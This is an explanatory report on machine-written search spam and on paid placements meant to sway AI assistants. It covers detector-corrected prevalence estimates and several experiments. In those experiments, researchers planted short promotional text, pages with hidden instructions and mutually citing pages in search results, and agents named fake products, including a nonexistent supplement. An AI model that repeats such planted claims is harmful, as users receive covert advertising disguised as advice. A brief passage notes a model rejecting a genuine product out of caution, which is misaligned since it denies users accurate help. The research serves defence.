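- **Extended:** the page meets the strict standard, its title closely matches a network article for the same client, or its byline names a network account. This catches copies on other websites.
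- **Broad:** the page meets the extended standard, or simply mentions the client in its title or text. A newspaper's independent review would count.

Of 1,580 pages, 4.5% met the strict standard, 7.2% the extended and 20% the broad. Removing genuine news outlets and mistaken matches lowers the strict and extended figures to 3.9% and 5.8%. The true share of network pages probably lies between the strict and broad figures. Meeting any of these standards does not show that someone paid for the page. The researchers chose questions that the network's articles target, so these figures are weak evidence about AI answers in general.

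The table gives the results for each assistant. The last two columns come from a separate set of 14 questions, discussed below.

| Assistant | Strict | Extended | Broad | Answers naming the client | Answers naming the category leader |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wenxin (Baidu) | 18% | 22% | 38% | 46% | 76% |
| Metaso | 5% | 8% | 25% | Incomplete | Incomplete |
| Gemini | 2% | 4% | 18% | 64% | 79% |
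| ChatGPT | 0% | 0% | 16% | 43% | 62% |
| Yuanbao (Tencent) | 0% | 2% | 15% | 38% | 67% |
| 360 AI Search | 1% | 7% | 15% | 74% | 64% |
| Google AI Mode | 0% | 5% | 13% | 57% | 62% |
| Google AI Overviews | 2% | 3% | 13% | 59% | 71% |
| DeepSeek | 0% | 2% | 5% | 36% | 64% |

Tang and colleagues write that every assistant cites pages attributable to the network. For ChatGPT, this holds only under the broad standard, which genuine coverage can also satisfy. Baidu's Wenxin supplied about 60 of the roughly 70 strictly attributed pages, and without it the strict share would be about 1%.

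Wenxin reached the network through Baidu's own publishing platform, Baijiahao, which supplied 27% of its citations for these questions. Assistants cited 13 of the 62 Baijiahao accounts that had promoted the relevant clients, compared with 4 of 391 such accounts on Bilibili. Li, Guan and colleagues found in *Auditing Source Exposure in Baidu and Google AI Search* (2026) that Baidu's AI overviews also draw heavily on the company's own sites. Most other assistants reached the network through copies of its articles on portals and aggregators.

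Some of these results may not match what ordinary users see, because the researchers queried ChatGPT and Gemini through third-party programming interfaces and the ChatGPT models were 2024 versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. They could not test ByteDance's assistant Doubao from the United States. According to *Experts raise alarm on AI data poisoning* (Cheng, 2026), ByteDance said after the broadcast that such systems did not affect Doubao, but GEOProbe offers no way to check that claim.

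### Do the answers name the clients?

For the second set of questions, the researchers selected 14 clients with sustained campaigns and asked eight assistants for recommendations in each client's category. The assistants named the client in 52% of 334 answers and a leading brand from outside the network in 68%.

The data can't establish that the leaders do better, because the 334 answers behind the 16-point gap come from only 14 questions, and answers to the same question tend to agree. When the researchers allowed for this, the plausible range for the difference ran from 37 points in the leader's favour to 7 points in the client's.

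The 52% figure also doesn't measure what the placements achieved. Comparing a client with a category leader is a demanding test, but it doesn't show how often assistants would have named the client without the campaign. To estimate that, the researchers would have needed data on similar small brands that bought no placements, or answers from before the campaigns began. Some clients have independent coverage that could explain why assistants named them. In the first set of questions, assistants named the client in 59% of answers that cited a page mentioning it and in 15% of the others, but a well-known brand would show the same pattern without the network.

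How often assistants named a client depended far more on the product category than on the size of the campaign. Assistants named the client in at least 79% of answers in five categories, including exam preparation and home storage devices, and in at most 17% in four, including cat food and air conditioners. Clients that had published more placements were named no more often. A separate test of 40 other clients, divided into four groups by volume, also found no trend. Assistants named them in 11 of 30, 11 of 29, 5 of 30 and 13 of 30 answers.

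This seems odd for a service that sells volume. It may be because an article only helps if an assistant retrieves it. *What Do Chinese-Language Generative Search Engines Cite and Surface?* reports that assistants named a brand 2.1% of the time when it appeared in one cited page and 59.9% of the time when it appeared in eleven or more. This is also a correlation, but the two results are compatible if assistants never retrieve most of the placed articles.

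Assistants repeated the network's claims in some answers but not in others. Wenxin described the "one king and four queens" hierarchy in two of three runs, while Google AI Overviews named a rival as king and attributed the client's title to commercial promotion. When the researchers asked whether a stock-advisory client was reliable, 19 of 25 answers mentioned its regulatory penalty. The GEO vendors that advertise through the network may benefit from it most. When the researchers asked which GEO vendors are good, 21 of 25 answers included at least one of them.

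### What the researchers recommend

Tang and colleagues want assistants to treat pages from one coordinated group as a single source, by merging copies and near-identical titles before writing an answer. They also want assistants to consider an account's history as well as the site that hosts it. If assistants name a brand because it appears on many pages, merging would remove much of the benefit of publishing the same article many times. But the researchers did not test this, and differently worded articles would be harder to merge.

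GEOHunter advises platforms to look for signs of coordination across accounts, since vendors can change an article's format within days. Its detection rule would be risky as a basis for automatic bans, because it flagged five of the seven ordinary accounts in the validation sample. It could work better for choosing accounts for human review. For similar reasons, the paper suggests that regulators pursue agencies and their pools of accounts instead of individual articles, and that anyone auditing AI search check who produced the cited pages.

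## How much of it is there?

Nobody has a good figure for the amount of machine-written search spam, because studies don't count it directly. Tang and colleagues counted promotional articles but did not test whether a machine had written them. Most other studies run a large sample through a text detector, software that estimates from wording alone whether a machine wrote a text, and report the share it flags. The flagged texts include many that aren't spam, such as a plumber's advice that ChatGPT tidied up.

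Platforms count the posts and accounts they remove. Digg banned tens of thousands of accounts in two months, but that count doesn't include the spam it missed. A removal count can also rise either because there is more spam or because the platform has got better at finding it.

Even accurate figures for machine writing and covert promotion wouldn't show how many posts are both. If 20% of a forum's posts were machine-written and 3% were covert promotion, anywhere from 0% to 3% could be both. The machine-written share is still an upper limit on machine-written spam, so if machines write only 1% of a forum's comments, at most 1% can be machine-written spam.

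### Correcting for the detector's mistakes

A detector misses some machine-written text and wrongly flags some human text, so the share that it flags is a mixture:

flagged share = true share × detection rate + (1 − true share) × false positive rate

The detection rate is the share of machine-written texts that the detector flags, and the false positive rate is the share of human-written texts that it flags by mistake. Solving for the true share gives:

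true share = (flagged share − false positive rate) / (detection rate − false positive rate)

Suppose a detector with an 80% detection rate and a 2% false positive rate flags 5% of posts. The true share of machine-written posts is then (5 − 2) / (80 − 2), or about 3.8%. In a sample of 10,000 posts, about 385 would be machine-written. The detector would flag 308 of them along with 192 posts that people wrote, so nearly two in five flags would be wrong.

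The result depends heavily on the false positive rate. If that rate is 1%, the true share is 5.1%, and if it is 3%, the true share is 2.6%. An error of one percentage point either way moves the estimate by about a third. At a false positive rate of 5%, the same data would fit a forum with no machine-written posts. Errors in the detection rate matter less, since a rate of 70% puts the true share at 4.4% and a rate of 90% puts it at 3.4%.

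When machine text is common, the estimate of its share depends more on the detection rate than on the false positive rate. If the detector flags 40% of posts and catches 80% of machine-written ones, the estimated share is about 49%, and changing the false positive rate by one percentage point moves it by less than a point. If the detector catches only 60% of machine-written posts, the estimate rises to 66%.

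Researchers usually estimate the false positive rate by running the detector on text from before November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. This is a good method, though the rate can vary with the writer. In *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026), an old detector built for GPT-2 flagged 1.9% of Reddit posts by users who were probably autistic and 1.5% of posts by users in general. Some of those posts may have been machine-written, but a 0.4-point gap could matter on a site where the true share of machine-written posts is around 1%.

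The detection rate is harder to measure, because it requires text known to be machine-written. Researchers mostly generate this text themselves, but a spammer may use a different model or different instructions.

### Medium, Quora and Reddit up to 2024

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2024) made an early comparison of platforms in *Are We in the AI-Generated Text World Already?*. They trained a detector on the output of 12 LLMs and ran it on about 1.17 million articles from the blogging site Medium, 245,000 Quora answers and 982,000 Reddit comments. The sample runs from January 2022 to October 2024, or to July 2024 for Reddit.

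On Medium, the share of posts flagged as machine-written rose from 1.8% to 37.0%. On Quora, it rose from 2.1% to a peak of 39.0% in August 2023, then fell to about 20% by autumn 2024. On Reddit, it rose only from 1.3% to 2.45%. The detector's training data labelled human posts polished by an LLM as machine-written, so some flagged authors probably wrote their own articles and asked for help with the style.

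Correcting for detector errors hardly changes the Medium figure but greatly changes the Reddit one. Sun and colleagues measured a false positive rate of 1.70% on older Reddit comments. If the detector's detection rate equals its benchmark accuracy of about 98%, the true share is about 0.8%, and more than two-thirds of the flagged comments are false positives. But in early 2022 the detector flagged only about 1.3% of comments. If that is the right false positive rate, the true share is 1.2%.

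In *Machines in the Crowd?*, La Cava, Aiello and Tagarelli (2025) also found little machine-written text on Reddit. They collected 38 million comments from 51 popular subreddits between 2022 and 2024, and analysed the 9 million that were at least 250 tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word). They counted a comment as machine-written only if a detector put the probability at 99% or higher. The highest monthly shares were 8.5% in r/teenagers in February 2023, 7.7% in r/malefashionadvice and 6.3% in r/askscience, while r/politics never exceeded 1.3%.

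These peaks are raw detector output. La Cava and colleagues describe r/teenagers as consistently high throughout their study, which began eleven months before ChatGPT's release, so some of the comments flagged there may be false positives. The 250-token minimum is a bigger problem for measuring spam. It excluded three-quarters of the comments, and a planted recommendation for a face spray can easily be shorter than that.

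*Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) found that posts and comments from 2024–25 received almost the same detector scores as those from 2021–22. This is weak evidence that machine writing barely grew on Reddit, because the study also tested its main detector, Fast-DetectGPT, and found that it doesn't reliably detect machine-written comments. La Cava and colleagues used the same detector.

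The correction formula is unreliable with a detector like that. Suppose it flags 5% of machine-written comments and 2% of human ones. If it flags 2.0% of a sample, the estimated true share is zero, and if it flags 2.3%, the estimate is 10%. The denominator, the difference between the detector's two rates, is so small that a tiny change in the data or in the kind of people posting could move the estimate from one to the other. The low figures for Reddit comments are therefore much weaker evidence than they seem, especially for the newest models.

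### LinkedIn in 2025 and 2026

In the largest recent platform study, *AI writing on social media is associated with greater engagement and productivity*, Wu, Ng and colleagues (2026) scored 995,629 LinkedIn posts of at least 50 words, published between June 2025 and February 2026. Their detector, EditLens, sorts texts into four classes from human-written to AI-generated. It classed 23.2% of the posts as AI-generated, but it also classed 6.6% of 109,355 posts from before ChatGPT that way. With a detection rate of 80%, the corrected share is 22.6%, close to the raw figure because the missed posts and false positives nearly cancel out.

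The detector was much worse at recognising human writing. It classified only 41.9% of the older posts as human-written, although people presumably wrote nearly all of them. For the recent posts, the figure was 15.3%. The drop is good evidence that LinkedIn posts have changed, but it doesn't show that LLMs helped write the other 85% of recent posts.

The sample also leans towards popular posts. The researchers drew posts at random from a commercial database, then added others that those posts' authors had published, commented on or reacted to. People react to posts they see, so posts that nobody read are probably underrepresented.

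On LinkedIn, heavy AI use looks more like an attempt to build an audience than traditional link spam. People who used AI most heavily put links in 12% of their posts, compared with 33% for those who used it least. They also wrote more about jobs and technology, and more often asked readers to share or comment. But counting links would miss placements meant for AI assistants, which only have to name the product.

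The table applies the correction to these four platforms. The data in the first three rows come from Sun and colleagues, and the data in the fourth come from Wu and colleagues. The last two columns give the true share assuming a high and a low detection rate.

| Platform and date | Flagged | False positive rate | True share if the detection rate is 98% | True share if the detection rate is 60% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
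| Medium, October 2024 | 37.0% | 1.8% | 37% | 61% |
| Quora, autumn 2024 | 19.8% | 1.4% | 19% | 31% |
| Reddit comments, July 2024 | 2.45% | 1.7% | 0.8% | 1.3% |
| LinkedIn, 2025–26 | 23.2% | 6.6% | 18% | 31% |

Ordinary detector error cannot explain such large differences between Reddit and the other platforms, unless the detector works far worse on Reddit comments. None of these studies covers X or Facebook. Wu and colleagues chose LinkedIn partly because few other platforms have posts long enough for a detector to classify accurately.

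### The web as a whole

Estimates for the whole web vary even more, partly because they cover different sets of pages. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026) analysed 490,000 English-language pages from Common Crawl, a non-profit web archive. In July 2026, 10% of all pages, including those from long before LLMs, showed significant signs of AI writing or editing. Among pages with a publication date after ChatGPT's release, 35% did. Pew Research Center, which published the study, cautions that only 10–15% of pages carry a publication date and that these aren't a random sample.

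*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) reports a much higher figure from the same archive. From a sample of 5.1 million pages in many languages, it estimates that 24% contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. The estimate for English-only pages was 33%. The overall share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and has grown by 8.1 points a year since.

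Unlike Pew's figure, this one is corrected for detector errors. Visokay and colleagues used a more elaborate version of the formula above, with separate error rates for different languages, text lengths and types of site. They estimated false positive rates mainly from pages archived before 2022, and detection rates from texts of known origin. Their estimate has a range, 22.9% to 24.4%, because it includes the uncertainty about those rates. The true share could lie outside that range if spammers and businesses use models that the texts of known origin don't represent.

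Correction explains only part of the gap between 10% and 33%. Visokay and colleagues counted only pages with at least 500 characters of main text, about 58% of those in the archive, while Pew's methodology describes no such minimum. If every page Pew flagged was long enough to qualify, leaving out shorter pages would raise Pew's 10% to about 17%. The rest of the gap must come from machine-written pages Pew's detector missed, or other differences in how the two teams selected pages and extracted their text.

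Pew and Wu et al. used versions of the same free detector but got very different results on text from before ChatGPT. Pew counted a page as AI-written if it scored at least 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, and flagged only about 1% of pages from that period. The LinkedIn posts that Wu et al. tested from that period scored 0.39 on average. LinkedIn's style may explain part of the difference, as may the compressed form of the detector that Wu et al. used. A false positive rate from one study can't safely be applied to another.

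Machine-written text is less common on well-linked websites, the kind that parasite SEO exploits, than on poorly linked ones. Visokay and colleagues ranked websites using PageRank, which measures how well other sites link to them. In the top tier, which includes WordPress.org, Wix and Vimeo, 11.6% of pages contained AI text, compared with 27.5% in the bottom tier of small businesses and personal sites. The top tier also includes institutions like Harvard and the US tax authority, so the 11.6% figure isn't specific to pages that members of the public can write.

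### Websites written mostly by machines

*DeGenTWeb* (He, Ardi and colleagues, 2026) classified whole websites instead of single pages. This helps with false positives, which are a serious problem when machine text is rare. In the paper's example, if 5% of sites were machine-written and a detector wrongly flagged 1% of the others, about a sixth of the flagged sites would be human-written.

The system selects 15 pages of English prose from a site, removes menus and other repeated text, and scores each page with a free detector called Binoculars. A simple classifier then labels the site based on the spread of the 15 scores. On test sites, it wrongly flagged 0.12% of the human-written ones and missed about 2% of the machine-written ones. With only one page per site, it missed about 15%.

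Among sites that first appeared in the researchers' Common Crawl sample in late 2022, 2.0% were classified as mostly machine-written. The share rose to 25.0% for sites from the first half of 2025, then fell to 20.9% for those from January to July 2026. The fall may not be real, because the detector, Binoculars, struggles with newer models. The system recognised none of the 67 sites that the researchers made with the website builder Wix in September 2026, and it missed every test site they generated with GPT-6.1 Sol or Claude Opus 5.5. If models like these wrote half of the machine-written sites from early 2026, the true share for that period would be more than 40%.

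Mostly machine-written sites appear often in search results. Between February and August 2025, He and colleagues gave Bing 10,000 how-to questions based on wikiHow titles. At least one such site appeared in the top ten results for 43.8% of the questions, and in the top twenty for 63.5%. Bing ranked these sites only slightly lower than the others, with a median position of 12 compared with 11. The true frequency is probably higher, because the researchers could classify only 18,169 of the 59,046 sites in the results.

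Money may be one reason people publish machine-written sites. In the study's Common Crawl sample, 79.6% of the mostly machine-written sites had a clear financial incentive, compared with 59.9% of the others. Much of this is open advertising, such as a heating contractor's own website with an appointment form. Among the sites from Bing's results, the two groups differed little.

Some of the sites look like search spam. One group of 32 near-identical sites had generic articles on topics like jewellery and science, and no advertisements. They all linked to sites that pay for links through SAPE, a Russian network, to improve their search ranking. Link farms like this are an old technique, but an LLM wrote these articles. DeGenTWeb can't find the equivalent on a forum, where a few planted comments would disappear among thousands of genuine ones.

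### Pages that AI assistants cite

Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026), in *Synthetic Sources?*, looked for machine-written pages among the sources that assistants cite. They put 712 questions about politics, health and the environment to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, which cited 26,266 different pages. The researchers could extract text from 19,154 of these, and Pangram, a commercial detector, flagged 16%. The shares for each assistant were:

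| Assistant | Share of all the sources it cited that Pangram flagged |
| --- | --- |
| Copilot | 27.8% |
| Gemini | 14.7% |
| Perplexity | 9.4% |
| ChatGPT | 7.3% |

Allaham and Diakopoulos found that the detector made no mistakes on 200 human-written texts and 200 that they had generated themselves. But it missed 31% of 105 articles from websites that journalists had identified as AI-generated. The researchers couldn't confirm that a machine wrote all 105, but the difference suggests that tests on researchers' own samples can overstate a detector's accuracy. If the detector catches 69% of machine-written texts and has no false positives, the 16% becomes about 23%.

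Most of these pages came from small websites. Reddit supplied only 61 of the 3,056 flagged pages, about 2%, but those 61 were 12% of the 520 Reddit pages that the assistants cited. The equivalent figure for Wikipedia was 1.3%. Reddit's 12% is around ten times the share of machine-written comments that Sun and colleagues' data imply for the site in 2024. This gap may exist partly because the pages are newer, the detector is different, and a page whose opening post is machine-written may count as machine-written even if people wrote every reply. Assistants may also favour the tidy, complete answers that LLMs tend to write.

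The audit measures exposure to machine-written text in general. Its questions covered topics such as climate change and vaccines, where advertisers often have little to sell. Questions about which mattress to buy could turn up more covert promotion, or more pages by human reviewers.

### Who makes the detectors?

Several of these estimates depend on Pangram, a company that sells AI detection. Pew used its free model, as did Wu and colleagues. Visokay and colleagues combined that model with Binoculars, and Allaham and Diakopoulos used the commercial version. Pangram did not carry out any of these studies, but it benefits if people believe that machine text is widespread and that its software can find it. Pangram staff have also co-written estimates, including one cited by Visokay and colleagues that found AI use in about 9% of American newspaper articles from summer 2025.

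The commercial detector did well in an independent test. He and colleagues ran it on 1,320 pages, half from their new Wix sites and half from 2014, and it classified all of them correctly. They did not use it for the main study because checking 100,000 sites would have cost more than $100,000, compared with about $300 for Binoculars.

Checking one Pangram model against another is much less informative. Pew found that the free and commercial versions agreed on 96% of pages, but Pew had chosen its cut-off score to bring their results close together. Visokay and colleagues left the commercial model out of their estimate because its errors were too similar to the free model's.

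Ahrefs, which sells SEO tools, reported in 2025 that 74% of new web pages include AI content. This figure can be compatible with Pew's 10%, since it covers only new pages and counts any amount of AI text. He and colleagues list the Ahrefs study among those with an opaque method or an unrepresentative sample.

### What a count of the spam itself would need

To estimate machine-written spam directly, researchers would have to start with a random sample of a platform's posts, including short ones and ones that moderators later removed. The sample would need to be large, because if one post in 200 is machine-written spam, 10,000 posts will contain only about 50 examples.

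They would then have to decide which posts are covert promotion. They often couldn't tell from the wording alone, as with the skincare reply, whose author could have been a customer or an employee. Account histories and the coordination signals that Tang and colleagues used would help. Researchers could check their method by buying placements and seeing how many it identified. They could also use the purchased posts to measure a detector's error rates on promotional text from the real market.

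Applying the detector only to promotional posts would make the correction less sensitive to errors in the false positive rate. If 3% of posts are promotion and LLMs wrote half of those, machine-written promotion makes up 1.5% of the platform. A one-point error in the false positive rate would shift the estimated LLM share of promotional posts by less than a point, and the platform-wide figure by about 0.02 points. If researchers ran the detector on every post instead, false positives from ordinary members could outnumber the spam.

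A count of posts gives the same weight to a comment that nobody saw and one that an assistant repeated to thousands of people. Estimating exposure would require data from the platforms, which hold the removed posts, account records and view counts, and from the companies that run the assistants, which hold the retrieval logs. Outside researchers can't make this estimate without help from both.

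## Does the spam change search results and AI answers?

A planted post changes an AI answer only if it gets through four steps:

1. A search engine indexes the page, meaning that it stores a searchable copy.
2. The assistant retrieves the page, or an excerpt of it, for somebody's question.
3. The answer cites the page.
4. The answer names the product.

An AI assistant that cites a thread containing spam doesn't necessarily recommend the promoted product. It might cite a Reddit thread for its advice on acne and never mention the face spray that a spammer promoted there, or it might name the spray to warn against it.

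Tang and colleagues found only a correlation between an answer citing a page that mentions a client and that answer naming the client. To find out whether planted text changes an answer, researchers have to add the text and keep everything else the same.

### Thirteen words in a search result

Zhang and colleagues ran that experiment at Cornell Tech and first published it in May 2026. They reused the 176 questions from their count of UGC sources, which cover 11 topics such as antivirus software, dating apps and cancelling an internet contract. They also used the same three openly available agents, STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink, all of which wrote their reports with GPT-4o-mini. The researchers put software between each agent and its search results instead of posting anything online.

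For each agent and topic, the experiment used the page of user-generated content that the agent had retrieved most often in ordinary runs. GPT-4o-mini then wrote about 13 words promoting a made-up product. Whenever a search returned that page, the software added those words to the page's snippet, the excerpt of about 25 words that appears under a search result. If no search returned the page, the agent never saw the promotion.

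In one run, the added sentence promoted Sol Azteca, a made-up Mexican restaurant near Austin. Co-STORM's report called it "highly recommended" and cited the Reddit thread.

| Agent | Received the text | Cited the page | Named the product | Named the product, among runs that received the text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Co-STORM | 60.6% | 60.6% | 30.7% | 50.6% |
| STORM | 76.2% | 55.2% | 37.1% | 48.6% |
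| OmniThink | 57.4% | 34.4% | 21.7% | 37.8% |

The last two columns are easy to confuse. Co-STORM received the text in 60.6% of runs and named the product in 50.6% of those, or 30.7% of all runs. The paper's abstract gives 38–51% as the share of reports that cited the text, but its results show that this is how often the agents named the product in runs where they received the text. They named it in 22–37% of all runs.

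Reports named a product only when the agent had received the text, so the text caused the mentions. This is much better evidence of an effect than a correlation between citations and product names.

Planting the text on three pages per topic instead of one raised the naming rate to 33–46% of all runs. For STORM and OmniThink, most of the gain came from the text reaching the agent more often.

### Topic, length and dilution

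The results varied widely by topic. When STORM received the text, it always named the invented roadside-assistance company but never the invented cryptocurrency. Zhang and colleagues suspect that models treat an unknown cryptocurrency as less credible than an unknown towing firm. Co-STORM named the fake brunch spot in 89% of the runs in which it received the text, but named the fake product in only 14% when the question compared two vacuum cleaners. For muscle-building and weight-loss supplements, the agents almost never received the text, because hardly any UGC pages came up repeatedly.

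The rates for single topics are imprecise because each topic has only 11 to 33 questions. On the topic of cancelling Xfinity internet, Co-STORM named the fake service in 41% of exposed runs in the main experiment, but in 72% in a separate test of text length. The text was about 13 words long in both cases, so the difference may be due to wording or chance.

In that length test, an eight-word text got the page cited in most exposed runs but often didn't get the service named. Co-STORM named the service in 15% of exposed runs when the text had eight words and in all exposed runs when it had about 21. Hal Triedman, one of the researchers, told 404 Media that a short text is especially convincing to an LLM if it closely resembles the question. He may be right, but the experiment didn't test this because it varied the text's length and not its resemblance to the question.

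The researchers also tested whether a long discussion would weaken the effect of the planted text. They gave the agents whole Reddit threads, typically about 1,000 words long, and added about 130 words at the end of threads on three pages per topic. The planted text made up 0.5–3.9% of everything the agents retrieved, yet the agents still named the product in 30–53% of exposed runs. The paper compares this with the one-page snippet test and finds little loss for Co-STORM. The three-page snippet test is a fairer comparison, and relative to it the rate fell by only 9 to 12 percentage points for every agent.

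### A fake supplement

After moderators of supplement forums reported real attempts at this kind of manipulation, Zhang and colleagues added a test with higher stakes. They collected posts by people deciding whether to take something, from subreddits such as r/Supplements and r/Peptides. They kept the posts about compounds with little evidence behind them and rewrote those posts as 460 questions. The planted text promoted a compound that doesn't exist, sometimes as a better alternative to the one in the question.

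Co-STORM received the text for 99 of the questions (21.5%), cited it for 97 and named the fake compound in 46 reports (10%). The researchers call these recommendations, but they counted any report that contained the name. Their published example includes the claim that some users switched to the compound "for better results in energy and recovery", which is close to a recommendation.

The 10% figure probably overstates the risk for supplement questions in general, because the questions tested came from Reddit posts and so were more likely than most to match Reddit pages. But one report in ten is a lot for someone asking about an obscure peptide, especially since the report may be the only thing they read.

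### What the sandbox leaves out

A real comment has to survive moderation and be indexed by a search engine, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they tested neither. The 13-word result also depends on software that always put the planted sentence in the snippet, whereas a real search engine picks its excerpt from a thread that may be thousands of words long. If moderators removed half of the planted comments and the snippet included a surviving one a fifth of the time, Co-STORM's naming rate would fall from 31% to about 3%. Those two fractions are made up, and nobody has measured the real ones.

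The researchers also had an advantage over most spammers because they could see every page that each agent retrieved. A spammer targeting a commercial assistant can see only the citations and has to guess the rest from ordinary search results. On the other hand, the whole-thread test put the text at the very end of the thread, where an agent is least likely to read it. A spammer could use fake votes to move a comment much nearer the top.

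Moderators catch some of these posts. A moderator of r/biohackers told 404 Media about a thread in which someone asked for advice on cholesterol, posted screenshots from a peptide-tracking app, waited for replies and then edited in a link to the app. The moderator eventually deleted the thread. Koebler reported that the subreddit has since banned new posts about peptides and hormone replacement therapy. This kind of ban protects the forum from spam but also blocks honest discussion of the banned topics.

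### A vendor's test on live Reddit

OtterlyAI, which sells software for tracking AI citations, tried something similar on the real site. It benefits if companies believe that such citations matter, and its account has serious faults, so the result is worth investigating but not yet established.

Between April and June 2026, the company ran two new subreddits about GEO and posted to each once a day for 60 days. In one, every post got about ten replies and twenty upvotes. The other had almost no activity. Six AI assistants and search features cited the busy subreddit 426 times and the quiet one 48 times. The company said the posts were identical and all the engagement was organic.

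Neither claim holds up. The median post was 670 words long in the quiet subreddit and under 20 in the busy one, according to the company's own figures. Tousseyn (2026) admits in OtterlyAI's later account, *Reddit GEO in 2026*, that the company "injected" the engagement and used bots. By then it had added two more subreddits to test votes and comments separately. Reddit removed all four around 22 June for content manipulation.

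Tousseyn gives two totals for the citations lost, 474 and 3,740, but the evidence supports a loss only in the hundreds. The smaller total is the sum of 426 and 48. The larger is probably a copying error, since it is one more than the 3,739 citations that the first report attributed to five established subreddits.

The test is still relevant to the indexing objection, because assistants were citing the two subreddits within two months, even though the subreddits had only 54 weekly visitors between them. The Bilibili accounts with nine followers had a similarly small audience. But the company counted citations rather than product mentions, and it asked about its own trade, where a new forum may face little competition. The gap between the two subreddits could be due to the fake engagement or to the differences in their posts.

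The citations declined gradually after the ban and stopped around 8 August, about seven weeks after Reddit removed the pages. Assistants may have kept citing the pages from stored copies. The final drop coincided with a general fall in ChatGPT's citations of Reddit, which Axios' *Reddit fades from ChatGPT citations* (2026) also reported, so it's unclear how long the citations of the removed pages would otherwise have lasted.

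### Which comments Reddit's own AI search selects

Reddit's AI search feature, Reddit Answers, writes its answers from posts and comments on the site. Goyal, Wang and Chandrasekharan (2026) audited it in *The Wisdom of the Loudest*, using 10,000 questions derived from real posts in 20 advice and support communities. They asked each question three times and compared the comments Reddit Answers selected with others from the same threads.

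Votes mattered most in which comments the system selected. The median selected comment had scored higher than 91% of its thread, compared with 45% for comments the system did not select. Only 0.5% of selected comments had a score of zero or less, compared with 5% of all comments. Of the selected comments, 92% replied directly to the post, compared with 53% overall. They had also appeared earlier, at a median of 1.2 hours after the post compared with 5.9.

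Formal comments were also more likely to be selected, and those written as personal experience were less likely, even after Goyal and colleagues controlled for votes and position. This probably favours LLM text, which tends to be formal unless prompted otherwise. The modest, chatty reply about the face spray might do better with human readers than with this system.

The author's karma, the reputation score that Reddit users earn from votes, made no significant difference in itself. An old account with plenty of karma may still help a comment survive moderation or attract votes, but it doesn't seem to affect the AI search directly.

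This evidence doesn't show that fake votes help a comment get selected for an AI answer. The audit is observational, and a comment's helpfulness may explain both its votes and its selection. Goyal and colleagues' main results held up when they tested for hidden factors of this kind, but they didn't plant any comments or buy any votes. If votes do affect selection, a moderately successful vote-buying campaign would influence the AI answer as well as the thread.

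Reddit Answers also removes most of the first-person wording that could show readers a claim is one person's experience. Words like "I" and "my" made up 3.3% of the quoted comments but 0.06% of the answers written from them. One person's claim that a product worked for them can therefore appear as general advice.

The same question often led to different sources. For questions from the larger communities, two runs of the same question used exactly the same posts only 42% of the time. A spammer who finds a planted comment in one answer therefore can't assume that the next person who asks will see it.

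### Would commercial assistants fall for it?

Zhang and colleagues did not attack any commercial assistant, because they would have had to publish false recommendations on the live web. They instead counted citations to user-generated content, which made up 3 of 748 (0.4%) in OpenAI Deep Research and 12.1% in Gemini Deep Research. Goyal and colleagues found a share as low as OpenAI Deep Research's when they put 1,000 of their questions to GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5. Only 18 of the 4,932 citations were to Reddit, and the models cited government and medical sites more often. When searching was optional, GPT-5 searched the web for only 20% of the questions.

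A comment planted on Reddit would therefore rarely have reached an answer from these OpenAI systems, however persuasive it was. An assistant can read a page without citing it, so its exposure to planted comments could be higher than its citations suggest. Questions about restaurants or mattresses might also lead to more forum pages than questions about tax or anxiety.

GPT-4o-mini is also an old model, and newer ones may be harder to fool. Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026) tested 13 more recent models in *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* For 44 questions on health, finance, law and consumer technology, they replaced some of the search results with pages promoting a particular product or service. An LLM then judged whether the final answer recommended it. Recommending a product is a stricter test than naming it, so the rates aren't directly comparable with the Cornell rates.

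Claude Sonnet 4.6 never recommended the target, GPT-5.4-mini recommended it in 0.8% of cases, and Gemini 3 Flash in 31.4%. The average was 13.4%. Newer or larger models weren't always safer, since Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended the target in 21.2% of cases.

The type of planted evidence made a large difference:

| Planted evidence | Average share of answers recommending the target |
| --- | --- |
| One page with instructions or claims hidden in its code | 0.3–2.4% |
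| One page that looks like an institution's | 14.2% |
| Three pages that seem to agree independently | 24.8% |
| Three pages that cite one another | 37.2% |

More distinct sources led to more recommendations, but repeating the same source did not, and a source's position in the results hardly mattered. This may help explain why Tang and colleagues found no link between the number of placements a client had and how often assistants named it. Even when an assistant retrieves hundreds of similar listicles, they may affect its recommendations little more than a single one would.

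Some answers also moved towards the planted claim without recommending the product, and a simple success rate doesn't count these. Caution can also lead a model to reject genuine products. In a side test with no planted text, Claude Sonnet 4.6 rejected OpenClaw, a real open-source agent framework, in 8 of 10 runs.

Unlike the Cornell researchers, Chen and colleagues assumed that the planted pages would always appear in the search results. Their figures therefore cover only what a model does with spam it has already retrieved.

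A few people have published test content online and then checked whether live AI assistants repeated it. In *I Ran an AI Misinformation Experiment. Every Marketer Should See the Results*, Makosiewicz (2025) of the SEO company Ahrefs invented a luxury paperweight company called Xarumei and spread three conflicting stories about it online. Most of the assistants tested repeated some of the false information. According to PPC Land, the first answers from Gemini and Google's AI Mode expressed doubt that the brand existed, but later answers included details from the planted Medium and Reddit posts, such as a founder's name and a workshop in Portland.

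Gizmodo's *You Can 'Hack' ChatGPT to Become the World's Best Anything* describes how the BBC reporter Thomas Germain influenced AI answers with a single article on his own website, which ranked technology journalists by their ability to eat hot dogs. Germain's *I hacked ChatGPT and Google's AI* reports that ChatGPT and Google's AI repeated the claim that he was the best, but Claude did not.

These tests show that false text can get through all four steps on commercial systems, but they are about the easiest cases possible. Search Engine Journal objected that Xarumei had none of the usual signs of a real brand and that the planted pages were the ones that answered the questions directly. In the other test, nobody else had written about hot-dog-eating journalists. Neither test is much evidence of how a new mattress company would fare, since it has to compete with thousands of existing pages.

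### Google rankings

There is much less evidence on ordinary search results. A study of rankings would miss parasite SEO in threads that already rank well, because a comment there reaches searchers without changing any ranking.

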